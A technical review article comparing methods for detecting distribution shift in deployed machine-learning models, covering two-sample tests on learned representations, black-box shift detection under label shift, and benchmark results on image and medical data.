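# Detecting distribution shift: two-sample tests on learned representations, conditional tests and conformal tests compared

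## Distribution shift and the logic of testing for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data and the one that produces the data the model receives in use. The accuracy developers measure before release holds for new data from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, more of the model's predictions may be wrong, and no error message will appear. Methods for detecting shift compare a reference sample from the original distribution with a deployment sample of newer data, which may come from a different one.

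US hospitals encountered this in spring 2020. Many use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients per day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first local case and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April, after nurses said they were getting too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which could by itself explain the higher rate.

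### Kinds of shift

An input x, such as a patient's record, has a label y, the correct answer for that input. The joint distribution of x and y can be factored in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), where p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, p(x), but not the relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a car is still "car".

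Under label shift, the class proportions, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more people have it. Label shift usually changes p(y | x) too. If the only input were a cough, the probability of pneumonia given a cough would rise during an epidemic, and a model trained on August's proportions would tend to underestimate it.

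Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the right translation of the same sentence depends on the region. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts any change in p(y | x) as concept shift, whereas the 2025 safety survey also requires p(x) to stay fixed.

Causal direction is a rough guide to which assumption is reasonable. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Real changes may fit neither exactly. Hospitals in 2020, for example, had a different mix of patients and a new disease at the same time. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that arises when a label shift and a covariate shift follow one another, partly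 because critics have found either assumption alone too narrow for common tasks.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Labels for deployment data tend to come late or not at all. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, worked with a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, so nobody can check its predictions on the day it makes them. Most detection methods therefore use only the inputs, or something computed from them, and can detect a shift only if it changes the input distribution p(x).

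Covariate shift always changes the distribution of inputs. Label shift changes it if the classes look different from one another, because changing the mix of classes then changes the mix of inputs. No test on inputs alone can detect concept shift that leaves the input distribution fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs. If every cat were relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the distribution of pictures would not change.

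Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested a label-free monitor for models that predict from rows of a table. They used ten datasets and scored the monitor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. When they changed the class proportions, the monitor scored 0.92 or more on seven datasets, but only 0.57 and 0.58 on two others, a bank's marketing records and diabetes readmissions, whose classes have heavily overlapping inputs. When they swapped the labels among the classes without changing the inputs, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the ten datasets the score stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. The one exception came from a sampling step that had slightly altered the inputs. The monitor thus responded more to the changes in class proportions,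 even though they barely affected accuracy. Swapping labels is an extreme case, and most concepts change slowly, but the monitor would miss a mild change too if the inputs stayed the same.

Labelled deployment data make it possible to test for more kinds of shift. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) gives separate tests for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x | y), p(y | x) and the joint distribution. Only the test of p(x) can be run without labels.

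### A hypothesis test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the alerts from its sepsis model have changed. It takes 200 patients from last year as the reference sample and 200 recent patients as the deployment sample. The model raised an alert for 18 of last year's patients (9%) and 42 of the recent ones (21%).

The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution and the gap is due to chance. The alternative is that the distributions differ. A test statistic is a single number that tends to grow as the samples diverge. Here it can be the gap between the two alert rates, which is 12 percentage points.

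How large a gap does luck produce? A permutation test answers this by shuffling, in steps that Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, lay out:

1. Compute the statistic on the real samples.
2. Pool all 400 patients, shuffle them, call the first 200 "reference" and the rest "deployment", and compute the statistic again.
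3. Repeat the shuffle many times, which yields the spread of gaps to expect under the null hypothesis.
4. Compare the real gap with that spread.

Shuffling is valid because the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. If k of B shuffles produce a statistic that large, the estimate is p = (1 + k) / (B + 1). For 18 alerts against 42, p is about 0.001, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in a thousand tries.

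Before looking at the data, the hospital fixes a significance level, alpha, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if p is no larger than alpha. Rejecting when nothing has changed is a type I error, or false alarm. Maia Polo and colleagues show that permutation p-values keep the probability of this error at or below alpha, whatever the data's distribution. The guarantee requires independent observations, so it would not hold if a patient who stayed for ten days entered the sample ten times.

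Missing a real shift is a type II error, and power is the probability of detecting the shift. Power depends on the size of the shift and of the samples. If the true alert rates are 9% and 21%, the hospital's test detects the change about nine times in ten with 200 patients per sample, but only about three times in ten with 50. A typical pair of samples of 50 might contain 5 and 10 alerts. The observed rate doubles, but p is about 0.26, so the test does not detect the shift.

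For this reason, a test that fails to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence that nothing has shifted. The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* distinguishes failing to reject the null hypothesis from accepting it, which requires other tools, such as equivalence tests or Bayesian methods. In an equivalence test, the user states how large a difference would matter and concludes that there is no meaningful difference only if the data rule out anything larger. Researchers often mistake a failure to reject for evidence of no effect. According to *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, between 38% and 63% of articles sampled from five journals in psychology, neuropsychology and conservation biology interpreted a nonsignificant result as "there is no effect".

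The Toronto data of Subasri and colleagues show how the mistake of treating a negative result as proof of no shift could lead someone to miss one. They tested the records of general medicine patients at seven hospitals and found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic taken as a whole. But when they tested the same period with a moving 14-day window, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

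### One input, a batch or a stream

Outlier detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, judges a single input, for example whether an X-ray is so unlike the reference data that the model's answer should not be trusted. A batch test compares two collections and does not assess individual members. Stream monitoring looks for the moment of change as data arrive, which requires repeated decisions about whether a change has occurred.

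The pneumonia case shows that a batch can shift without containing outliers. Every X-ray in January could pass an outlier detector, because the training data contained both healthy and infected lungs and only their proportions have changed. A batch of 200 patients would yield 0.2 positive results on average at the August rate and ten at the January rate. Chance would almost never produce ten if the August rate still held. The images themselves can also change too slightly for any one of them to look unusual. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reports that in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, which nobody would notice from one digit.

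A distribution that has not changed still produces rare inputs. Among a million images, about a hundred will be of a kind that turns up once in ten thousand. An outlier detector may be right to flag each of them, even though the distribution has not shifted.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both approaches on aerial photographs. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% on images like its training set to 84.4% on images from another collection. Six methods that score one image at a time reached AUROC values of only 0.71 to 0.77. Batch tests generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images, and one of them did well even at 16. These results do not show that batch tests are better overall, because the measure for batches was the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm, which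 does not count false alarms on normal windows. Batch tests also delay detection, since a drone that needs 64 photographs for each test produces no result until it has collected all of them.

Testing a stream of data is also difficult because the significance level limits the probability of a false alarm only for a single test. A hospital that tests a new batch every day at alpha = 0.05 should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the distribution never shifts.

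### Why tests use representations

The alert rate in the hospital example is one number per patient, but images and text do not come in that form. Even a tiny colour image, 32 by 32 pixels, is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the exact wording of a paragraph may never recur. Testers therefore usually compute a shorter vector from each input, called a representation, and compare those vectors. A representation is learned if a trained neural network computes it. A network transforms its input layer by layer, and a tester can use the numbers from a late layer, as Almansour and Tonguz did with the layer just before the classification layer, or the class probabilities at the end, as in the Toronto study.

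The gain is in power. Reddi and colleagues examined tests that use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from the average similarity of points within and across the two samples. They took two bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same spread σ in every direction, that differ in the mean of one coordinate only. With the usual rule for setting the similarity scale, the squared discrepancy is approximately

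MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (e σ² (d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.72.

As dimensions are added, the numerator stays the same but the denominator grows, because only one coordinate is informative and the other d − 1 add only noise to every comparison. Going from 10 dimensions to 3,072 makes the squared discrepancy about 256 times smaller. The sampling error does not shrink by the same factor, so the test needs more data to distinguish the discrepancy from zero. Pixel values in real images are correlated and not normally distributed, so for them this factor is only a rough guide.

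Earlier experiments had suggested that such tests lose little power in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues attributed this to the kind of shift those experiments used. If the mean moves by one unit in every coordinate, each added dimension provides more evidence of the shift, so the problem becomes easier. They proposed holding the information-theoretic difference between the distributions (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) constant as dimensions are added. When they did this, power fell in all their examples.

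A representation helps to the extent that it keeps the coordinates in which the shift occurs and drops the rest. If it drops the coordinates that shift, a test on the representation cannot detect the change.

### What a practitioner has to settle

The first step in testing for distribution shift is to decide what to compare: raw inputs, a network's features, its predictions or, where labels exist, the relation between inputs and labels. This choice determines which shifts the test can detect. The choice of test then depends on the form of the data (one number per input, a long vector or a category) and the number of observations.

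How often to test depends partly on the trade-off between speed and power. Frequent tests on small batches can detect a shift quickly, but each test has little power and false alarms add up. Larger batches give more power but delay detection. This delay is longer for a hospital with a few dozen admissions a day than for a website with a million daily visits, because the hospital needs more time to collect a batch of the same size.

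The last decision is how to interpret and respond to an alarm. A rejected null hypothesis shows that two distributions differ, but not that the shift is harmful, meaning that it lowers the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. A hospital might respond by reviewing recent cases, labelling more data or switching the model off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. The more drastic the response, the fewer false alarms the hospital can tolerate.

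## Choosing the representation to test

Nobody knows in advance what a shift will change, so testers choose among general-purpose representations, each of which tends to keep some kinds of information and lose others.

### What each option keeps and discards

Raw inputs retain all the information in the data, so a test on them can in principle detect any change in p(x), but the test loses power in high dimensions. For a table with ten columns, raw inputs may be enough.

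Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and keeps each input's position along the first few. Rabanser and colleagues report that for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 components keep about 80% of the variance of the 3,072 pixel values. PCA drops the directions in which the reference data barely vary. This can be a mistake, because a change in something that used to be nearly constant, such as a faint mark from a faulty sensor, is easiest to detect in those directions.

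A random projection multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, so it needs no fitting and does not favour high-variance directions. However, each output value combines many input values, which dilutes a change confined to a few pixels.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the input into a short vector, and the decoder produces a reconstruction of the input from that vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the vector keeps information that helps to rebuild a typical reference image and tends to lose fine detail. Testers also use untrained encoders, which have random weights. Such an encoder is a kind of nonlinear random projection, although its convolutional layers still combine neighbouring pixels.

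The deployed classifier provides several representations without further training. Its class probabilities, one number per class, keep what helps to tell the classes apart and tend to lose everything else, such as which scanner took an X-ray. Hard labels keep only the most probable class. If the typical probability of "pneumonia" for infected patients fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the probabilities would show the drop but the hard labels would not change. The features in the network's last hidden layer keep more than the outputs do, but training has still shaped them for one task. Almansour and Tonguz tested such features from three networks on aerial photographs. The same detector performed differently depending on the network and on the collection of shifted images, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

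Self-supervised encoders learn without labels. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered copies of each image and trains a network to give the copies similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. The network has to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another, which may include the scanner or the patient's sex. It also becomes insensitive to the alterations, so an encoder trained on recoloured copies could detect colour shifts poorly. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data for many uses, often with self-supervision. The vector they compute from an input is called an embedding.

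Another approach is to train a domain classifier to tell reference data from deployment data. The classifier learns a representation for the shift at hand, but training it uses up part of the deployment sample.

A tester should fit any other representation on data outside both samples. A classifier, for example, is usually more confident on its training images than on new ones. If the training images served as the reference sample, the classifier's class probabilities would differ between the samples even without a shift. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their representations on training images and then compared validation images with test images.

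### How a reduction can hide a shift completely

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray scanners and retires the older one. The hospital's classifier assigns a pneumonia probability of 0.9 to every infected patient and 0.1 to every healthy one, whichever scanner took the image.

| Kind of X-ray | Share of reference sample | Share of deployment sample | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, healthy | 45% | 0% | 0.1 |
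| Old scanner, pneumonia | 5% | 0% | 0.9 |
| New scanner, healthy | 45% | 90% | 0.1 |
| New scanner, pneumonia | 5% | 10% | 0.9 |

In both samples, the output is 0.1 for 90% of the X-rays and 0.9 for the other 10%. The output distributions are identical, so a test on them would detect this shift no more often than it raises false alarms, even with a million X-rays. A test on the pixels might detect it with far fewer.

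The same construction works for any reduction that gives two different inputs, a and b, the same vector. If the reference data consist only of a and the deployment data only of b, the distribution of the representation stays the same even though every input has changed. PCA, random projections, autoencoders and classifiers generally map many inputs to the same vector. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but speculate that such shifts are extremely unlikely unless someone designs them.

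Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, designed feature shifts inside real networks that leave the outputs unchanged. They took two published chest X-ray classifiers that compute 1,024 features from an image and turn them into scores for different findings, of which the study used five. The last step is the linear map z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of features, z is the vector of five scores and W is a 5 × 1,024 matrix. Only five independent directions of change in the features can affect the five scores, so the other 1,019 have no effect. If δ is a shift in one of those directions, then Wδ = 0 and W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

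They moved the features of every image by three different distances along such a direction in each classifier, which gave six artificial shifts. An MMD test on the five scores detected none of them, and the same test on 64 principal components of the features detected all six. This comparison favoured the feature test, because they had derived the direction from the leading principal component, which PCA keeps. But the feature test also detected more of the ordinary changes to the images. Across 30 conditions, including blur, noise, rotation and altered brightness, it raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for the score test. The extra sensitivity has a drawback, since in the six artificial cases the feature test raised alarms about changes that could not affect any prediction.

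### Why outputs are enough under label shift

Testing the deployed classifier's outputs for shift is called black-box shift detection because it does not require access to the classifier's internals. Lipton and colleagues showed that label shift always changes the distribution of these outputs, provided the classifier meets a fairly mild condition.

Label shift leaves the appearance of each class alone, so the classifier treats the members of each class as it did before. If ŷ is the predicted class, p(ŷ | y) stays the same and only the class proportions change, from p(y) in the reference data to q(y) in deployment. The distribution of predictions in deployment is therefore

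q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y), summed over the classes y.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If a share π of patients have pneumonia, it flags a share 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.70π of all X-rays. That is 10.7% when 1% of patients have pneumonia and 17% when 10% do. Any change in π changes the flag rate. The hospital can also solve for π, so a flag rate of 17% implies that π = (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10%. This works even though the classifier is poor. When 1% of patients have pneumonia, more than nine in ten of its flags are false.

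The method would fail if the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate, because π would then drop out of the formula. With more than two classes, the general condition is that the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each class, is invertible. Lipton and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class proportions do. The proof also requires every class in the deployment data to occur in the reference data, so it does not cover a new disease.

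A classifier that treats viral and bacterial pneumonia identically breaks the condition. If viral cases rose and bacterial cases fell by the same number, its predictions would not change. With hard labels, the condition also fails if a rare class is never the most probable one. Using class probabilities instead often solves this, because the classifier can still give the rare class a higher probability for its true members than for other inputs. A developer can check the condition before deployment with labelled reference data. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest minimum singular value. This value measures how strongly the predictions respond to the change in class proportions that is hardest to detect.

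The method was tested on MNIST's handwritten digits, with some of the fives removed from the reference data. When half the fives were removed, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the pixels, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. Training the classifier for longer increased the KS test's power.

For other kinds of shift, the guarantee holds in only one direction. A real difference in the output distribution always means that the input distribution has changed, because the same input distribution would produce the same output distribution. But the input distribution can also change without affecting the output distribution, as in the case of the retired scanner.

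### The 2019 comparison and its reproduction

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether black-box shift detection also works for other shifts, in the study that later work usually takes as its baseline. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and applied ten types of simulated shift to the test images:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- rotation, translation and zoom, combined at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier err
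- removal of images of one class
- two combinations of altered images with changed class proportions

Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images (for class removal, of the images in the affected class). Every experiment was repeated on five random splits of the data, with alpha at 0.05 and between 10 and 10,000 deployment images. The PCA, random-projection and autoencoder representations had 32 dimensions, and the class probabilities had ten.

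The table gives the share of shifts each combination detected. The KS rows come from a separate test on each number in the vector, with a correction for running many tests. The MMD tests stopped at 1,000 images because of the computation they require.

| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
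| Trained autoencoder | KS | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Principal components | KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Random projection | KS | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Trained autoencoder | MMD | 0.38 | 0.59 | – |
| Principal components | MMD | 0.38 | 0.55 | – |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
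| Hard labels | Chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Class probabilities with KS tests did best, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Reducing the dimension of the data did little by itself to improve the KS tests. At 1,000 images, PCA, random projections and both autoencoders scored within 0.02 of raw pixels. At 10,000 images, PCA was clearly worse than raw pixels, probably because it had discarded information useful for detecting the shifts.

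The best representation also depends on the test. Class probabilities were the best choice for KS tests and the worst for MMD at 1,000 images. This may be because a good classifier's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. KS tests use only the order of the values, so they can detect a change from 0.0001 to 0.001, which barely affects the distances that MMD uses.

The averages also hide large differences between shifts. The best method needed only 20 images to detect every case in which the deployment sample contained nothing but zeros or aeroplanes (class 0 in the two datasets), some of them altered. It did badly on three kinds of subtle shift:

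- **Weak noise.** It detected 10% of cases at 1,000 images and still only 10% at 10,000.
- **Class removal.** It detected 7% of cases at 100 images, 40% at 1,000 and 70% at 10,000.
- **Contamination of 10%.** When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 25% of cases at 100 images and 54% at 1,000. When it affected all of them, the figures were 64% and 84%.

The result for class removal is consistent with the method's proof, which covers only label shifts such as this one. The proof concerns the true distributions and does not guarantee power in a finite sample. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers that class's share of all images only from about 10% to about 9%.

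The tests also detected the shift between MNIST's training and test sets, which users generally assume are random draws from one distribution. The images that a domain classifier scored as most distinctive included many sixes. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues judged this shift harmless to the classifier.

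These numbers may not generalise far. One NeurIPS reviewer of Rabanser and colleagues' paper found it odd to average results over MNIST and CIFAR-10, and another pointed out that the study covers only images. For a single type of shift, each detection rate comes from 30 trials (two datasets, three proportions and five splits), so small differences between rates mean little.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (October 2026), Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, mostly engineers at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, published a partial reproduction. They reran KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and an MMD test. Their detection rates differed from the original ones by 0.030 to 0.053 on average, depending on the method. The largest gaps were for random projections, where the new rates were about 0.14 lower at 10 and at 1,000 images. They could not fully explain the gap at 1,000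 images.

The reproduction supports the published numbers for those baselines, but it did not include class probabilities or autoencoders, so the original study's main finding, that class probabilities with KS tests work best, has not been reproduced. Pullu and colleagues' results do support the reviewer's point about averaging. At 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. Both KS methods detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, tests on class probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts across both datasets at the same sample size, presumably because these attacks target the classifier's outputs and hardly alter the pixels.

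### Outputs and self-supervised features detect different shifts

Results from small images with simulated noise are a limited guide to hospital data. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by selecting real images so that the deployment sample had more or fewer sick patients, women, or images from a given scanner or dataset. They drew each pair of samples 200 times and compared KS tests on class probabilities with MMD tests on features from several encoders, reduced to 32 principal components.

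Tests on outputs were much better at detecting changes in disease prevalence, which is a label shift. With 1,000 images, feature tests detected fewer than half of these changes on average. Feature tests were better at detecting covariate shifts. On 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while features from every encoder except one with random weights detected at least 80%. When the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, the output test detected fewer than 5% of shifts, which is no better than chance at a significance level of 0.05. Nobody had designed this shift to leave the classifier's outputs unchanged, so output tests do seem to have near-complete blind spots in practice, contrary to what Rabanser and colleagues speculated.

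The choice of encoder also mattered. Tests on the disease classifier's own features missed a fall from 44% to 25% women in one X-ray collection, even in large samples, and so did tests on features from a network trained on labelled everyday photographs. Tests using self-supervised encoders detected 85% of changes in the sex ratio on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs was sometimes better than one trained on the same type of medical image, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

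These results differ in part from an earlier benchmark on retinal images, cited by Roschewitz and colleagues, in which MMD tests were less accurate than output tests and domain classifiers. The choice of encoder and shift may explain part of the difference, since in Roschewitz and colleagues' data the output test beat the feature test on some shifts and did much worse on others.

Because nobody knows beforehand which kind of shift will occur, Roschewitz and colleagues ran both tests and corrected for the extra comparison. With 1,000 images, the combined detector caught nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher for the output test.

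The two tests together can also help to name the kind of shift. After an alarm, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference data so that its classes have those proportions.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
4. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift. Check the outputs as well: if they differed before the resampling but not after it, prevalence has changed too.

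With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. With 500 images (250 exams for mammograms), it correctly identified an average of 89% of changes in scanner or source. The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Recalibrating the outputs can correct for a change in prevalence, but may make predictions worse if the cause is a new scanner.

The procedure has two weak points. Step 3 takes a nonsignificant result to mean that no covariate shift remains, so it can misclassify a mixed shift as a pure prevalence shift when the sample is small. Step 1 uses a method that assumes label shift, but a new scanner can change the outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease. The good results suggest that neither problem was severe for the shifts tested, but the procedure could go wrong for others.

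### Comparing activation graphs

One way to detect covariate shifts that barely change the classifier's outputs is to use a second encoder. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel et al., 2024) instead extracts more information from the deployed classifier.

In a neural network, each connection between two neurons multiplies the incoming number by a weight, and the next neuron adds up the results. If a neuron receives 3 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −2, the connections carry 1.5 and −2, which add up to −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give the same sum, but the connections then carry 0.5 and −1. The activation graph of an input, G(x), preserves this difference because it is a table of the values that every connection in a layer carries.

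The method computes the average activation graph, Ḡᵢ, of the training examples in each class i. For a new input, it then measures the distance to each average:

MAGDiff(x)ᵢ = ‖G(x) − Ḡᵢ‖,

where the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all connections. With ten classes this gives ten numbers per input, and KS tests compare their distributions in the two samples.

Because the weights are fixed, the formula simplifies. If hₖ is the k-th number entering the layer and h̄ᵢₖ is its average for class i, then

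MAGDiff(x)ᵢ = √( Σₖ wₖ² (hₖ − h̄ᵢₖ)² ),

where wₖ² is the sum of the squared weights on the connections that start at k. For a fully connected layer, the representation is thus a list of distances between the input's hidden features and the centre of each class, with more weight on features that have strong outgoing connections. A noisy image of a seven may still get a probability near 1 for "seven" yet lie unusually far from the typical seven.

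Arnal and colleagues compared MAGDiff with class probabilities on five image datasets, using the same KS tests for both, so any difference in power comes from the representation. Averaged over noise, blur and geometric changes of different strengths, tests on MAGDiff had 41% power with 100 images and 80% with 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for class probabilities. The gap was largest for blur. When half of 100 MNIST images had the strongest blur, tests on MAGDiff detected the shift 92% of the time, and tests on class probabilities detected it 5% of the time.

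MAGDiff's advantage was smaller in other experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, MAGDiff on the last layer did slightly worse than class probabilities (44.9% against 46.2%). It was clearly better (53.7%) only when computed two layers further back. It brought no improvement for label shift, where the class probabilities already contain most of what the network has learned about the labels. Combining MAGDiff with the class probabilities did not help much either, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter correction that more tests require. By contrast, the combined detector of Roschewitz and colleagues gained a lot from a single additional test on features from another network.

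### Foundation-model embeddings

Foundation models are an attractive source of representations because one downloaded network can serve many monitoring tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues tested RetFound, a model trained on a large set of retinal images. On the retina data, its features worked about as well as those of the other self-supervised encoders, with no significant difference, so its size and specialised training brought no clear benefit there.

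Much other recent work studies related problems instead of comparing two samples. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares foundation models with ordinary networks and autoencoders. It fits a model to the reference features and scores each new image by how well the image fits that model. Because this method detects individual outliers, the rankings may not hold for tests on batches.

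For tables, *TABMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) turns an entire labelled dataset into a single vector and measures the distance between the vectors of two datasets. On nine prediction tasks with known shifts, it compares the ranking of the shifts by this distance with their ranking by the average loss of accuracy measured in earlier work. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.933 for the better of the paper's two models and 0.733 for a set of hand-designed statistics. With nine tasks, that gap amounts to a few places in the ranking. The distance comes without a p-value, so it is not a test, and computing it requires labels for the deployment data.

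These embeddings can lose small local changes in an image. Many vision models divide an image into small patches, compute a vector for each patch and then combine these into one vector for the whole image. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes survive the combining step. They altered tiny areas of chest X-rays, in some cases by blurring a square of 8 by 8 pixels in an image of 1,024 by 1,024, and trained a linear classifier to tell altered images from clean ones using only the embeddings. The X-rays came from three collections with 492,724 images in total.

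The classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.524 (0.5 is chance) on the whole-image vectors of five foundation models, but nearly 1 on the vectors of only the patches that contained the change. The models therefore lost the information when they combined the patches. An older type of network had the same problem. Averaging all the patch vectors did not help detect the smallest blurs or fine textures, though larger blurred areas were easier to detect with either this average or the model's own whole-image vector. The same models were reasonably good at recognising diseases that affect large parts of the image (AUROC 0.64 to 0.91), so good results on a standard medical benchmark do not show that an embedding keeps small details.

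This was not a test of distribution shift, and a linear classifier can miss differences that a nonlinear test would find. Still, if a classifier cannot separate altered images from clean ones when half of its training examples are altered, an MMD test on the same vectors with a few hundred images is unlikely to do much better. A shift of small local changes, such as a new marker in the corner of each X-ray or a few dead pixels, could go unnoticed. Muthyala and colleagues recovered the signal by using only the relevant patches, but someone must specify where in the image to look, which is hard when nobody expects the shift.

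## Choosing the two-sample test

Converting the inputs to vectors gives m reference vectors x₁, …, xₘ and n deployment vectors y₁, …, yₙ to compare with a two-sample test. All the tests described here keep the false alarm rate at about alpha or lower if the observations are independent. They differ in which shifts they can detect with a given amount of data and in how much computation they need.

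### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as patients' ages. Let F(z) be the share of reference values that are at most z, and G(z) the same share in the deployment sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves,

D = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|,

and for large samples p ≈ 2 exp(−2D² mn / (m + n)). Suppose 60% of last year's patients were 65 or younger, but only 40% of this year's. If that is the largest gap, D = 0.2, and with 200 patients per sample p is about 0.0007.

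A representation with K features needs K tests, and each can raise a false alarm. Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which reports a shift only if the smallest of the K p-values is below alpha/K. The probability of at least one false alarm is then at most K × alpha/K = alpha, even if the features are correlated. Each test becomes stricter as K grows. With 200 points per sample and alpha = 0.05, the gap has to reach about 0.14 with one feature, 0.19 with 32 and 0.24 with 3,072. The correction is stricter than necessary if the features are strongly correlated.

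KS tests take little compute because they only have to sort each feature's values. They can detect a change in a feature's mean, spread or shape, but they have little power if the change affects few inputs. If 1% of the inputs change, no feature's cumulative distribution curve moves by more than 0.01, however extreme the new values are.

KS tests run on each feature separately miss shifts that change only the relation between features. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) uses a standard example called Blob. The reference points form nine round clusters on a three-by-three grid. In the deployment sample, eight of the clusters are stretched along a diagonal, but each coordinate on its own has exactly the same distribution as before. KS tests on the two coordinates would therefore detect this shift no more often than they raise false alarms, whatever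 the sample size. A KS test on position along a diagonal could detect it, so the choice of representation matters here.

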